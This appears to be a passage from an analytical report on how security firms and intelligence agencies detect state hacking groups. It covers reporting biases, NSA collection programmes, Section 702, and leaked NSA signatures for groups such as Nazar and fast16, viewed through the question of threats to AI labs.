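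Geography also distorts the record. In the data that Suarez-Roman and colleagues collected, Laos and Uzbekistan ranked only 78th and 86th by number of reported attacks, and all of those attacks were espionage. Criminals presumably attack people there too. It is likely that few security firms have customers in either country, and that they write about attacks there only when they come across spies.

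### Why firms publish, and why they keep quiet

Security firms publish reports to attract buyers for their private reports and to win the industry's respect, according to Guerrero-Saade (2016), who wrote *The ethics and perils of APT research* while working at the Russian security firm Kaspersky. Firms also compete to publish first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence*, they often compare findings privately while an attack is still unclear and then coordinate what they release, but the firm with the first detailed analysis gets most of the attention.

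Public reports serve as advertisements, so they need a good story. A researcher at a prominent firm told Maschmeyer and his co-authors that a public report has to contain something unique, such as a previously unknown software flaw or an unusual tactic. A famous victim or a notorious group also helps. For a tester, this means that public reports probably exaggerate how inventive state hackers are. Firms have less reason to write about a break-in that relied on a stolen password and patience, even if it was the group's most successful operation that year.

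Firms have several reasons to withhold findings. Their contracts protect customers who want break-ins kept secret. A public report also alerts the hackers, who may change their tools so that firms lose track of them. Guerrero-Saade describes firms removing victims' identities, important features of the malware and server details from public reports because these serve as leads for later investigations. He adds that government institutions have pressured firms into dropping sensitive investigations that customers had asked for.

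Fear of a foreign government can have a similar effect. When Palo Alto Networks left China out of its February 2026 report, allegedly on executives' orders, it had five offices in China and more than 70 people there listed as employees on LinkedIn. The firm had publicly blamed China for hacking as recently as September 2025, according to the Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal. The report still contained strong hints. The hackers worked in a time zone that includes China, and they turned to Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. In May 2026, hackers exploited a flaw in Palo Alto's own firewalls and the firm again named no country, though SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking* said the evidence pointed to China. Caution about attribution is often reasonable, and outsiders can't tell whether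 a firm is being careful or afraid. Testers need details of how the malware worked much more than they need the name of the country.

### The firm's own country

Most threat intelligence firms are North American, and the governments they accuse are mostly America's rivals. When the commercial reports in Maschmeyer's sample blamed a state for an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran 35 times out of 40. The independent centres named those three in six cases and other governments in 11, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, none of which the firms had blamed. The independent sample is small, and the centres have their own bias because they look for attacks on dissidents. Still, the firms were clearly missing or ignoring attacks that a few university researchers could find.

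Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. China, Russia and Iran hack a great deal, and American firms' customers are the sort of organisations they attack. American intelligence targets few of those customers, so an American firm would see less of its own government's hacking even if it were eager to expose it.

A security firm may be reluctant to expose its own government's hacking, because it may lose government contracts. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that "a US-based provider will never report on US spying activities". "Never" is too strong, since even American firms have exposed tools that apparently came from Western agencies. Firms also take a risk when they expose a foreign government. Guerrero-Saade argues that other countries treat such a firm as a proxy for its home government, however honest its research, and may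 shut it out of their markets. A buyer who wants fewer gaps in coverage therefore needs firms from different countries, which can be awkward for an AI lab if one of those countries is likely to try to steal from it.

### What paying customers get

Public reports are only a small part of what firms know. In 2018, a customer of one of the vendors that Bouwman and colleagues studied might have received about 100 reports a month. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found only 160 public reports on hacking campaigns published in that whole year, across all publishers. The comparison is rough, because the paid reports also covered crime and included short alerts, but the difference is large. The vendors released only a small fraction of their reports to the public, and they removed the accompanying indicators first.

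Paid reports may also be less skewed than public ones. In the two vendors' reports, civil society was the third most common target, after government and finance. The categories don't exactly match those of Maschmeyer and his co-authors, since Bouwman and colleagues included international organisations. But the difference suggests that firms see many attacks on activists and charities that they don't publicise, and that public counts therefore understate what the firms know.

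The reply doesn't explain the low overlap, though, because Bouwman and colleagues measured it in the paid feeds. The information a firm keeps to itself might overlap more with what its rivals know, but nobody outside the firms has compared those files.

Customers can get some of this unpublished knowledge by asking. Subscriptions often include about ten questions a year, which the vendor's analysts answer by searching their own data. The head of threat intelligence at one bank told Bouwman and colleagues that his team had used such questions to test vendors. After an advanced group attacked the bank, the team separately asked four vendors what they knew about it. One had nothing, and the other three each had a theory. The bank checked the theories against its own records and found that two were right and one was completely wrong. It repeated the test a few more times and then chose the two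 vendors that had been right.

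## What can signals intelligence see, and what does it miss?

The vendors that the bank questioned had to work backwards from traces on victims' computers. An intelligence agency can also start from the hackers' end, and the victim doesn't have to be its customer. It can record traffic, get into command servers and the hackers' own computers and offices, order communications companies to hand over data, and trade intelligence with allied agencies. Each of these methods, even when it works, answers some of the five questions much better than others.

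| Means | Victims | Methods | People and unit | Purpose | Next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic | Often | Partly | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Command servers | Often | Often | Rarely | Often | Sometimes |
| Hackers' computers and offices | Often | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Data from providers | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Allied agencies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |

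### From the cable to the captain's office

An agency with a tap on the right cable could see the engine maker's infected machine contact the server in Singapore every few hours, followed by three nights of large transfers. If machines at a shipyard contact the same server, the agency has found a second victim, perhaps before the shipyard or any security firm knows. Identifying the hackers is harder, because the captain's team reaches the server through a home connection and another rented machine. The agency has to match the timing of traffic on each leg of the route, which requires access to cables in several places.

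An agency that gets into the command server may find the tools, the stolen files and also the tasking, the instructions about what to collect. Tasking is good evidence of purpose. If the sergeant asks for cooling-system drawings from three different shipbuilders, his government is probably designing a ship. But he has no reason to name the officer who wants the drawings, or to store a list of next month's targets on a server he rented for this month's work.

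The agency usually needs access to the captain's office to get the order, the target list and the staff's names. The computers there might also hold a half-finished program that the team hasn't yet used on anyone. Dutch intelligence got inside a Russian group's network, but such access is hard to get, and an agency can easily lose it when the hackers replace a laptop or move to another building.

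If the captain uses a commercial service for some of his messages, the agency may be able to get them without breaking in. An order from America's foreign intelligence court can require Apple to hand over email, photos and device backups stored in its cloud, along with subscriber details and connection records, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A disciplined team would keep its instructions on government systems that no foreign company runs, so this method works best against people who are careless or who mix work with private life.

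Allies give an agency access to cables, victims and language skills that it doesn't have on its own. They can also invite it to search their networks for hackers, which lets it collect much the same evidence as an incident responder. US Cyber Command, whose commander also directs the NSA, calls these searches "hunt-forward" operations. It carried out 11 of them in nine countries before the 2020 American election, according to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021).

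Governments sometimes identify the people or units behind hacking without explaining how they did so. When American and foreign agencies warned in 2025 about activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon, the NSA linked it to three named Chinese companies that supply the Ministry of State Security and the army. Those names may have come from signals intelligence, a leak, an informant or a company register.

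### BYZANTINE RAPTOR

One of the clearest public examples of access to a command server began in July 2009, when analysts at the NSA's Threat Operations Center, which did both defence and espionage, examined malicious files aimed at users in the Department of Defense. The files led them to the internet address of a command server that hackers based in Asia were using in a series of intrusions the agency called BYZANTINE RAPTOR. An internal NSA article from April 2011, which later leaked, describes what happened next (NSA, 2011).

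The NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, used the address to gain lasting access to the data passing through the server. Analysts in Hawaii could then read the tasking for a Chinese operation against the United Nations and, occasionally, documents the operation had stolen. The NSA stored this material in PINWALE, a database of intercepted traffic. The Hawaii team alerted the analysts who covered the UN whenever new documents arrived. Those analysts wrote three intelligence reports about current events.

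According to the article, the operation depended on a defensive find. The NSA's hackers could attack the server because somebody had first analyzed a malicious file and found an address in it. A security firm protecting the same users could have done that analysis equally well, but it couldn't lawfully have broken into the server.

The NSA benefited from its role as well as its legal powers. It helps to protect military networks, so it could get evidence from a heavily attacked victim, much as a security firm does from a customer. A leaked slide published by Der Spiegel (2015) lists at least 30,000 incidents and 500 significant intrusions in Defense Department systems under BYZANTINE HADES, a broad American code name for Chinese hacking that evidently included BYZANTINE RAPTOR. The slide also lists more than $100 million spent on assessing damage and rebuilding networks. The agency had no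 comparable supply of evidence from private companies.

The UN operation addressed two of the five questions by identifying a victim and giving the NSA a good idea of what the hackers wanted. The article identifies no Chinese officer or unit. American officials sometimes had to rely on the same weak clues as everyone else. The Washington Times (2011) quoted a State Department cable that used domain registration details to draw what it called a "tenuous" connection between BYZANTINE HADES and the Chinese military in Chengdu.

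The three reports were also about the events in the stolen documents, so a tester would have found nothing in them to imitate. This is a general problem with fourth-party collection. The agency may value a hacking group mainly for the secrets it steals from others, which gives the agency a reason to leave the group alone. The article mentions no warning to the United Nations, but that omission proves little, because the article is a short success story meant to encourage cooperation between two halves of the agency. It also doesn't show how often such operations succeed.

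### Taking foreign hacking tools apart

Intercepted data from a hacking operation is often unreadable at first, because hackers disguise or encrypt it. In 2010 the NSA had a branch called TRANSGRESSION to deal with this. According to the leaked NSA slides *TRANSGRESSION Overview for Pod58* (2010), its original task was to "discover, understand, evaluate, and exploit" foreign hacking tools and the channels through which they receive commands and send out stolen files. By February 2010 it was meant to break codes for colleagues who defended networks, collected intelligence from other countries' hackers, or ran cyber operations.

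The branch used most of the methods already described. It ran more than 50 automated jobs a day on XKEYSCORE, a system for searching intercepted traffic, and got other data directly from the NSA's own hackers. The FBI, Cyber Command, and air force and navy investigators supplied more.

Much of the protection was weak. BYZANTINE RAPTOR used a modified form of base64, a standard way of writing any file with 64 ordinary characters, each of which represents six bits. Base64 isn't encryption, since everyone knows which character represents which bits. The hackers had shuffled the characters, but their program has to contain the new order to work, so an analyst with a copy of the program can look it up instead of trying all of the roughly 10^89 possible orders.

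Other groups made similar mistakes. ADJUTANT VENTURE used a fixed key, so an analyst who extracted it once could read every message encrypted with it. Another group put the information needed to set the key in each message's header. WIDOWKEY used three layers. The first combined every byte with the same secret byte, which leaves only 256 possibilities to test. The second was a fixed mask, and the third was Triple DES, a real cipher that analysts would normally get past by finding the key.

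A program recovered while defending one victim can also give the agency the key to decrypt traffic it has intercepted from all the others. A security firm can extract the same key, but can try it only on its own customers' traffic.

Because of TRANSGRESSION, it is also too simple to say that agencies know people while firms know methods. In the engine case, the foreign agency had only the messages in the captain's office. If it had also had the server's traffic and a branch like TRANSGRESSION, it could have described the sergeant's program as well as the security firm could, and probably followed him through networks the firm didn't know about.

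### Borrowing someone else's spies

An agency can do fourth-party collection without a break-in. NSA's *Is there fifth party collection*, an undated exchange on an internal question-and-answer site, defines it as getting data "passively or actively" from another actor's hacking. A GCHQ contributor added that the idea is older than hacking. In the 1970s, a British station broke the cipher of one country's security service and found that the traffic included messages the country had intercepted from its neighbour.

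An NSA employee gave a more recent example. The agency had next to no access to North Korea, but South Korea, a US ally, was putting a lot of effort into hacking it. The NSA got into the South Korean hacking programme, found North Korean officials whose computers it had infected, and collected the stolen data at the points where it came out. Some of those officials worked in North Korea's own hacking programme, so the NSA was learning about North Korea's state hackers by spying on South Korea's.

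It then increased its own efforts against North Korea because, the employee wrote, "you dont want to rely on an untrusted actor". South Korean hackers had chosen the targets, and they could have changed them at any time, lost their access or discovered the Americans. Borrowed access can help an agency get into a network, but it is a poor basis for forecasting what a group will do next.

These documents were leaked, and those with dates are more than fifteen years old. The NSA's current reach isn't public. There has been time for foreign hackers to read the files and fix the mistakes described there, and for the NSA to find new ones.

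### The blind spot at home

If the captain's team attacks an American company, it can rent its command server in Virginia instead of Singapore. The NSA then isn't allowed to treat the server as it treated BYZANTINE RAPTOR's, because by law it collects intelligence abroad. Surveillance inside the United States is mainly the FBI's job and usually requires a court's approval.

General Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA and Cyber Command, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2021, soon after the SolarWinds break-ins and a wave of attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers came to light. He said foreign hackers understood American law well enough to rent a service from an American internet provider, carry out an attack and take the server down before anyone could get a warrant. The problem, he said, was that "we can't see all of the dots". He also complained that legal barriers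 and disincentives kept companies from sharing information with the government, which made it hard to understand the full extent of an intrusion.

The limits on domestic surveillance gave the NSA a convenient explanation for failing to stop two major attacks. Russia's SVR must have prepared much of the SolarWinds intrusion outside the United States, where the NSA was free to look, so those limits can't explain why the agency apparently missed that work. At the same hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand reminded Nakasone that a year earlier he had spoken of understanding America's adversaries better than they understood themselves. He replied that he had been talking about their interference in elections.

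Still, the gap is real, and Nakasone didn't ask Congress to close it by letting the NSA watch domestic networks. The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a ‘blind spot’ for detecting attacks* (2021) reported that he raised other options, such as better information sharing and rules requiring internet companies to know who their customers are. He said the balance between privacy and security was at the heart of the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. In April he repeated that he was "not seeking legal authorities", according to SC Media's *Should NSA monitor your networks?* (2021). Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021) reported that he and other intelligence leaders wanted closer partnerships with industry to cover the blind spots.

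Other officials had already conceded that companies see things the government can't. Tonya Ugoretz, who headed a federal centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats, told a conference that security firms have a "very unique insight that the U.S. government is not going to have". Her example, in The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, was WannaCry, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017. Private analysts soon suspected North Korea, and the intelligence agencies did too, but with less confidence.

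One company then used its records of internet traffic to pinpoint when the attack began and which machine was infected first. It did this by tracing connections to a particular web address, which WannaCry contacted before it either spread or stopped. The company gave the data to the Department of Homeland Security. Ugoretz's centre got permission to pass the data to the intelligence agencies, which added what they knew and reached the high-confidence judgement that the White House announced. Neither the company nor the agencies had enough evidence alone, and they might never have combined it if someone at the centre hadn't known that the company's data existed.

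Several leading AI labs are American. If hackers attack one of them from servers rented in the United States, the NSA may see the planning abroad and the stolen files leaving the country, but very little in between. The lab, its cloud provider and its security firm hold most of the evidence about the break-in itself.

### What Section 702 adds

The main law that narrows this gap is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA. FISA normally requires the government to get an order from a special court for each target by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the intelligence agencies choose targets themselves under rules that the court reviews every year. They may target only foreigners outside the United States, but American communications companies must help.

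Suppose the captain has an account with an American email service. An NSA analyst records why the agency believes the user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful intelligence. The agency can then order the company to supply the account's communications, without a separate court order for the captain. This is much faster than the ordinary procedure, and the agencies use it for far more targets. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025 and 606 under FISA's individual orders.

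It doesn't remove the blind spot, because the agency still needs to know which account to target. If the sergeant rents a server in Virginia under a stolen American identity and abandons it within a week, there may be no reason to believe he is foreign until he has gone. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help. The change was reportedly meant to cover data centres, though this was not officially disclosed, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). That could help with rented servers, though critics feared the wording also covered landlords and coffee shops.

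Officials consider Section 702 valuable against hackers, but they publish few details. The US Intelligence Community's fact sheet *FISA 702* (2026) says it has helped stop plots against critical infrastructure and defence companies' networks. It also reports that Section 702 information appeared in 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief and 24% of NSA reports in 2025, but those percentages cover every subject, including terrorism and fentanyl. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026) includes hackers among the roughly 350,000 targets but doesn't say how many of the targets are hackers.

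George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that much of the law's impact in his time was in cybersecurity. He also disliked releasing examples, because they show adversaries what the agency can do. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check his claim.

Some foreign hackers' communications seem to reveal far more intended victims than any security firm could find from its customers' records alone. The NSA normally hides the identities of Americans and American companies in its reports, but other agencies can ask it to reveal them. At their request, it revealed 24,487 identities from Section 702 reports in 2025, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to get into American critical infrastructure. If other requests stayed level, that report accounted for more than 11,000 identities.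 A single report also caused a jump in 2023.

The leaked slides list "FAA password recovery" among TRANSGRESSION's tasks in 2010. The NSA commonly used "FAA" for the 2008 act that created Section 702, so the branch was probably using material from American providers to recover hackers' passwords.

### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had refused to extend it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. But collection has continued. The court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire. Companies must still comply or face contempt proceedings, and they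 keep their protection from lawsuits.

The current approval probably lasts until 17 March 2027. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculated that date without access to the order, which is unpublished. Congress had not restored the law as of early December 2026, but supporters want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress and 26 other groups oppose that plan (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, Demand Progress, 2026).

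Many opponents want the agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. This could affect hacking victims, because the law counts an American company as a "U.S. person". An analyst checking whether foreign hackers had discussed an AI lab might search for the lab's email addresses or domain names. A warrant rule might slow that search, unless Congress made an exception or the lab consented.

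If the law isn't renewed by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications it wants from an American company. Once somebody has identified a captain in a foreign military intelligence service, he should be easy to describe as an agent of a foreign power, but it is much harder to describe an unknown customer behind a suspicious account that way. A lapse wouldn't stop the NSA from breaking into foreign servers abroad, as it did with BYZANTINE RAPTOR.

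### Encryption and analysts' time

Encryption limits every method that collects data in transit. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient have the keys, so a provider can't hand over readable messages even under a court order, though it may still have account details and connection records. If hackers use standard encryption properly, an agency tapping a cable gets little more than addresses, times and volumes. To read the data, the agency has to get into a machine at one end, which takes separate work for each group.

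Collected data is useless until somebody examines it, and agencies must divide their attention between state hackers and wars, terrorism, weapons and drugs. The approved categories for Section 702 surveillance are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, narcotics. Hacking has no category of its own, so state hackers presumably come under foreign governments. TRANSGRESSION, which handled tools from many hacking groups, appears to have had fewer than twenty staff in 2010, including one on loan from Australia. The employee who described the South Korean operation said the agency wasn't "super interested" in that country until its hackers began targeting the United States more.

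Joining the pieces also takes people. The UN documents became intelligence reports because a team in Hawaii kept alerting the right analysts. The Cipher Brief reported that in 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts of more than 40% to her staff, including whole offices that coordinated work across agencies. If no analyst has the job of looking for threats to AI companies, an intercepted order to steal a lab's model weights could go unread until after the theft.

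## What do leaked files show about who knew first?

Firms and agencies rarely disclose when they first noticed a hacking group, so outsiders usually can't tell who noticed it first. A leak can make a comparison possible by exposing one side's private records. The most useful leak came in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a collection of NSA hacking tools. Most experts looked first at the attack programs, but researchers in Budapest were more interested in some small scripts. The NSA's hackers ran these scripts on computers they had broken into, to find out whether another country's hackers were already there.

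### The NSA's watch list

The scripts came from an NSA team called Territorial Dispute, or TeDi. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers*, the agency set up the team after hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from defence contractors in 2007. The team was supposed to catch such thefts as they happened. Later it also helped the NSA's own hackers avoid sharing a machine with anyone who might steal their tools or attract investigators.

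The Shadow Brokers probably stole the files in 2013. They contain 45 signatures, labelled only SIG1 to SIG45. Each one makes the script look for traces of one hacking operation, such as a file name or an entry in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Most signatures list two to five traces, while a security firm may collect hundreds for a single group.

Two or three telltale signs were enough to recognise a group, an intelligence official told The Intercept, so the short lists don't mean that the NSA knew less. The Hungarian researchers suspected that secrecy was another reason to keep them short, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices*, since a short list reveals less to the operators and to anyone who steals it. The operators didn't know whom they were looking for, and when they found something, they might be told only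 to pull back or get help.

The researchers, from CrySyS Lab at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, had to work out which group each number stood for. They searched Google for the file names and registry entries, and compared them with the lab's collection of about 150 terabytes of malware. This turned up thousands of samples. They identified only a handful of groups for certain but had plausible guesses for many others, including Russian, Chinese, French, Israeli and South Korean ones.

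They also used the signature numbers to estimate rough dates. An intelligence source said the team wrote a new signature whenever somebody found a new suspected group, so a lower number should mean an earlier discovery. SIG8 looks for Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and a former official said the team added it in 2010. If the order is reliable, the team wrote SIG25 between then and the theft in 2013. The estimate for SIG25 is 2011. This method can't give an exact date, and it fails if somebody later added new indicators to an old signature.

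### Three groups that the firms hadn't exposed

SIG25 matches Dark Hotel, a group probably based in South Korea that spied on executives, officials and charities, mostly in Asia. The NSA was apparently watching for the group's tools about three years before the public heard of it in 2014, when Kaspersky exposed some of its attacks.

Kaspersky identified SIG27 in 2018. *DarkUniverse*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes it as a group active from 2009 to 2017. Kaspersky found only about 20 victims, in countries including Syria, Iran, Russia and Ethiopia, but believed there had been many more. The hackers made themselves hard to track by writing a separate email for each victim, compiling a fresh copy of the malware just before sending it, and opening a new account with a commercial storage service to control each infected machine. Kaspersky said with medium confidence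 that the group was probably connected to one known since 2013, so security firms may already have known something about it.

The third group was not identified until 2020. CrySyS Lab had wrongly linked SIG37 to Chinese hackers before the researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade traced it to a previously unknown group, probably Iranian, which he called Nazar. The signature looks for a file named Godown.dll, and Check Point Research's *Nazar* (2020) found that this file only shuts down the computer. Other parts of the malware record sound, keystrokes and the screen, but they use a lot of code copied from public projects, so the NSA's list was evidently not limited to the best hackers.

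Nazar also shows why a public report is a poor guide to when firms first knew something. An antivirus database from 2015 already detected Godown.dll and listed other files from the same malware, so at least one firm had the main pieces of the malware five years before anyone published an explanation. An antivirus firm can block a file without knowing that a government made it, so Check Point Research went a bit far in concluding that some firms were "already fully aware" of the activity.

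| Group | Sign that the NSA knew | Sign that a firm knew | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hotel | About 2011, from the signature's number | 2014 at the latest | 2014 |
| DarkUniverse | By 2013 | 2018, possibly part of it earlier | After 2018 |
| Nazar | By 2013 | 2015, as detected files | 2020 |

The NSA had an advantage with Nazar because it was looking at machines in Iran, where a Western security firm would have had few customers. ETDA, a Thai government agency that keeps a catalogue of hacking groups, quotes Guerrero-Saade's suggestion that the malware appeared only on Iranian machines that the NSA had also broken into. He also considered whether Nazar might be a system for monitoring people inside Iran, but had little confidence in that idea.

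The signatures don't show how much the NSA knew about any of these groups. The agency may have had the names of Nazar's programmers, or only a strange file that turned up on several Iranian computers. A tester would learn far more from Kaspersky's description of how DarkUniverse worked than from the indicators in SIG27.

The NSA also may not have found all 45 operations itself. One signature appears to match the group behind Operation Aurora, an attack on Google that the company announced in January 2010. The team could have taken such indicators from a security firm's report. As of 2018 nobody had identified SIG32, although one of its indicators led to malware that the security firm Trend Micro had catalogued in 2010. SIG32 could be an undiscovered state group or something much less significant.

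### What the list leaves out

The leak also included a much longer file listing more than 5,000 driver names. A driver is a program that runs deep inside the operating system, which makes it a good place to hide malicious code. Most entries carried an instruction to pull back because the file was unknown. *King of the Hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2019) points out that some of these files were ordinary utilities, such as programs for burning CDs, so the NSA's hackers were apparently prepared to abandon a successful break-in over ordinary software they didn't recognise.

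Regin, a spying platform shared by the NSA and its closest allies, appears in neither list. The NSA must have known about it, since tools in the same leak contain related code. So a group's absence doesn't show the agency had missed it. Guerrero-Saade thinks the agency probably kept details of Regin from this team so that one leak or captured tool wouldn't expose everything.

He also found only a few old components of another toolset, which Kaspersky calls the Lamberts. The file labelled one version friendly and a later version unknown. Either part of the NSA didn't know what an ally or another American agency was doing, or the people who did know never updated the file. The list therefore shows what some NSA hackers needed to recognise in about 2013, which is much less than the agency knew.

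### fast16 and the problem of friendly tools

One entry in the driver file was especially odd. For a driver called fast16, the instruction was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

In April 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security firm SentinelOne, published *fast16*, which traces the name to a driver compiled in July 2005 and a second program, compiled that August, which carried the driver from one computer to another. When Windows read certain engineering programs from disk, the driver used 101 rules to find the code to change. It altered that code in memory so that the programs produced wrong results, and left the files on disk intact.

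SentinelOne could only suggest which engineering programs the malware targeted. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed two of them, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high-explosive detonations. Its makers were almost certainly trying to disrupt nuclear weapons research, and nuclear experts told Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's site, that Iran was the target. The site's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes how the malware waited until the simulated uranium core reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, then replaced the real results with false ones so that engineers would think the explosion had not compressed the core enough. Because the malware spread across the network, rerunning the simulation on another computer there would give the same wrong answer.

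The NSA had fast16 on its list by 2013, thirteen years before the public learned what fast16 did. This is the agency's longest apparent lead over the firms, but it may not be evidence that the NSA was good at finding foreign hackers. Zero Day reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally made fast16, and the relaxed instruction to operators fits that. If so, somebody in the American government or an allied one knew about fast16 because they had built it. The same objection applies to SIG8, the signature for Stuxnet, which America and Israel created, and to SIG16, which a former official identified as Israeli.

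Fast16 is embarrassing for the security firms, whoever made it, because the carrier program was in VirusTotal's shared collection for nearly a decade before SentinelOne explained it. When the explanation came out, only one antivirus engine flagged the file, with limited confidence. Guerrero-Saade had found the sample in 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose. He and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually used AI to help.

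The malware had also avoided the firms' products in 2005. Before spreading to a computer, it checked for 18 security products, including those of Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky, and normally did not spread there if it found one. A firm whose product was on the list would have had no infections in its records for its analysts to find.

### Antiy's objection

The Chinese security firm Antiy disputes SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* accepts that fast16 dates from 2005, but objects that 2010 is only the year Stuxnet became public. Stuxnet's makers had registered internet domains for it by 2005, and it reached Iran years before anyone discovered it.

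Antiy is right about that. Zero Day independently calls the two operations contemporaneous. Stuxnet's development followed fast16's by about a year, and Stuxnet reached Iran in 2007. People make the same mistake with security firms' discoveries when they treat the publication date as the beginning.

The date of the upload is less certain. Antiy gives 2016, which would mean the sample was available before the Shadow Brokers published the driver file in April 2017 and gave outsiders the clue. Zero Day gives October 2017, after the file was published, and suggests that somebody from the Shadow Brokers might have uploaded the sample.

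### Security firms catch American hackers too

Kaspersky announced in February 2015 that it had found the Equation Group, its name for a highly skilled hacking operation that most experts link to the NSA. The discovery began in March 2014, when Kaspersky examined a computer at a research institute in the Middle East and found malware from at least six groups, including suspected British, Israeli, French and Russian-speaking ones. According to Guerrero-Saade, Kaspersky wrote a detection rule based on an Equation Group driver from that computer and uncovered more than a decade of the group's work. The group's programmers had reused encryption code in many tools, so finding one tool led to others.

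Securelist dates the group's operations to 2001 and possibly 1996, so the NSA had stayed ahead of the security industry for at least 13 years. But Kaspersky, working from outside with the ordinary resources of an antivirus company, exposed a large part of the NSA's toolkit two years before the Shadow Brokers published the driver file.

CIA discussions that WikiLeaks published in 2017 slightly corrected the earlier account of the Equation Group. They describe its tools as a collection used by at least two groups at two organisations. Kaspersky was right that the tools belonged together, but shared tools don't show that everyone using them worked for the same organisation.

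Symantec had similar success with the CIA. In 2014 it began tracking a group it called Longhorn after finding an unusual attack hidden in a Word document. It eventually counted 40 targets in at least 16 countries. Symantec judged the group to be a well-funded intelligence operation from an English-speaking country in North America, based on its working hours, its targets and the language in its code. WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking documents in March 2017. The following month Symantec showed that development dates and technical specifications in those documents matched Longhorn's malware.

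The leak gave Symantec a name for a group it already understood fairly well. Kaspersky considers Longhorn the same toolset as the Lamberts, most of which were missing from the NSA driver file. So two antivirus companies may have known more about the CIA's malware than the NSA hackers who relied on that file. This makes it hard to argue that agencies always know first, although people elsewhere in the American government obviously knew what the CIA was doing.

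### How far to trust Chinese reports about the NSA

Chinese organisations publish much more about American hacking than American firms do, for the commercial and political reasons that shape all public reporting. Their accounts might fill that gap, but it is often hard to tell which findings are their own and which came from Western leaks.

The China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance's *Review of Cyberattacks from US Intelligence Agencies* (2023) compiles analyses by other organisations from around the world. It can be useful as a collection, but a Kaspersky or Symantec finding repeated in it is not a second, independent sighting.

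Pangu Lab, a Chinese research team, made a stronger case in February 2022. It said it had found a backdoor called Bvp47 on a Linux server at an important Chinese institution in 2013, but couldn't operate it without the attackers' secret key. The Shadow Brokers later published files containing a key that worked. This is good evidence of a link to the Equation Group, because a working key is hard to explain as coincidence. The claim to have found the backdoor in 2013 is much weaker, because Pangu Lab didn't publish it until nine years later, after the Equation Group had become famous.

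In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security firm 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They said the hackers used 41 tools, 16 of which exactly matched tools in the Shadow Brokers' files. Anyone could have downloaded those files by then, so the matches don't prove much by themselves. They also reported that nearly all the activity took place during office hours on the American east coast and that it stopped on American holidays. The timing is better evidence, and Mandiant has used similar clues as evidence against China, but outsiders couldn't check it without the logs.

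The accusation is believable, since a Chinese university that does military research is an obvious target for the NSA, but it doesn't help much to show who knew first.

Some parts of Antiy's report on fast16 are also more reliable than others. Its correction of the timeline is easy to check and holds up. Its claim that SentinelOne published the research as psychological warfare against Iran rests mainly on the timing and on SentinelOne's government contracts. SentinelOne had suggested three programs as possible targets, including PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings. Antiy treated all three as established and warned about bridges and dams. Symantec's later work confirmed only one of them, LS-DYNA, and found that the sabotage was aimed at simulations of explosives.

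### One Chinese unit seen from both sides

The leaked slides on BYZANTINE HADES allow a direct comparison between the NSA and Mandiant. BYZANTINE HADES covered a lot of Chinese hacking, but Mandiant's report covered only the group APT1, so the fair comparison is with a smaller part of BYZANTINE HADES called BYZANTINE CANDOR.

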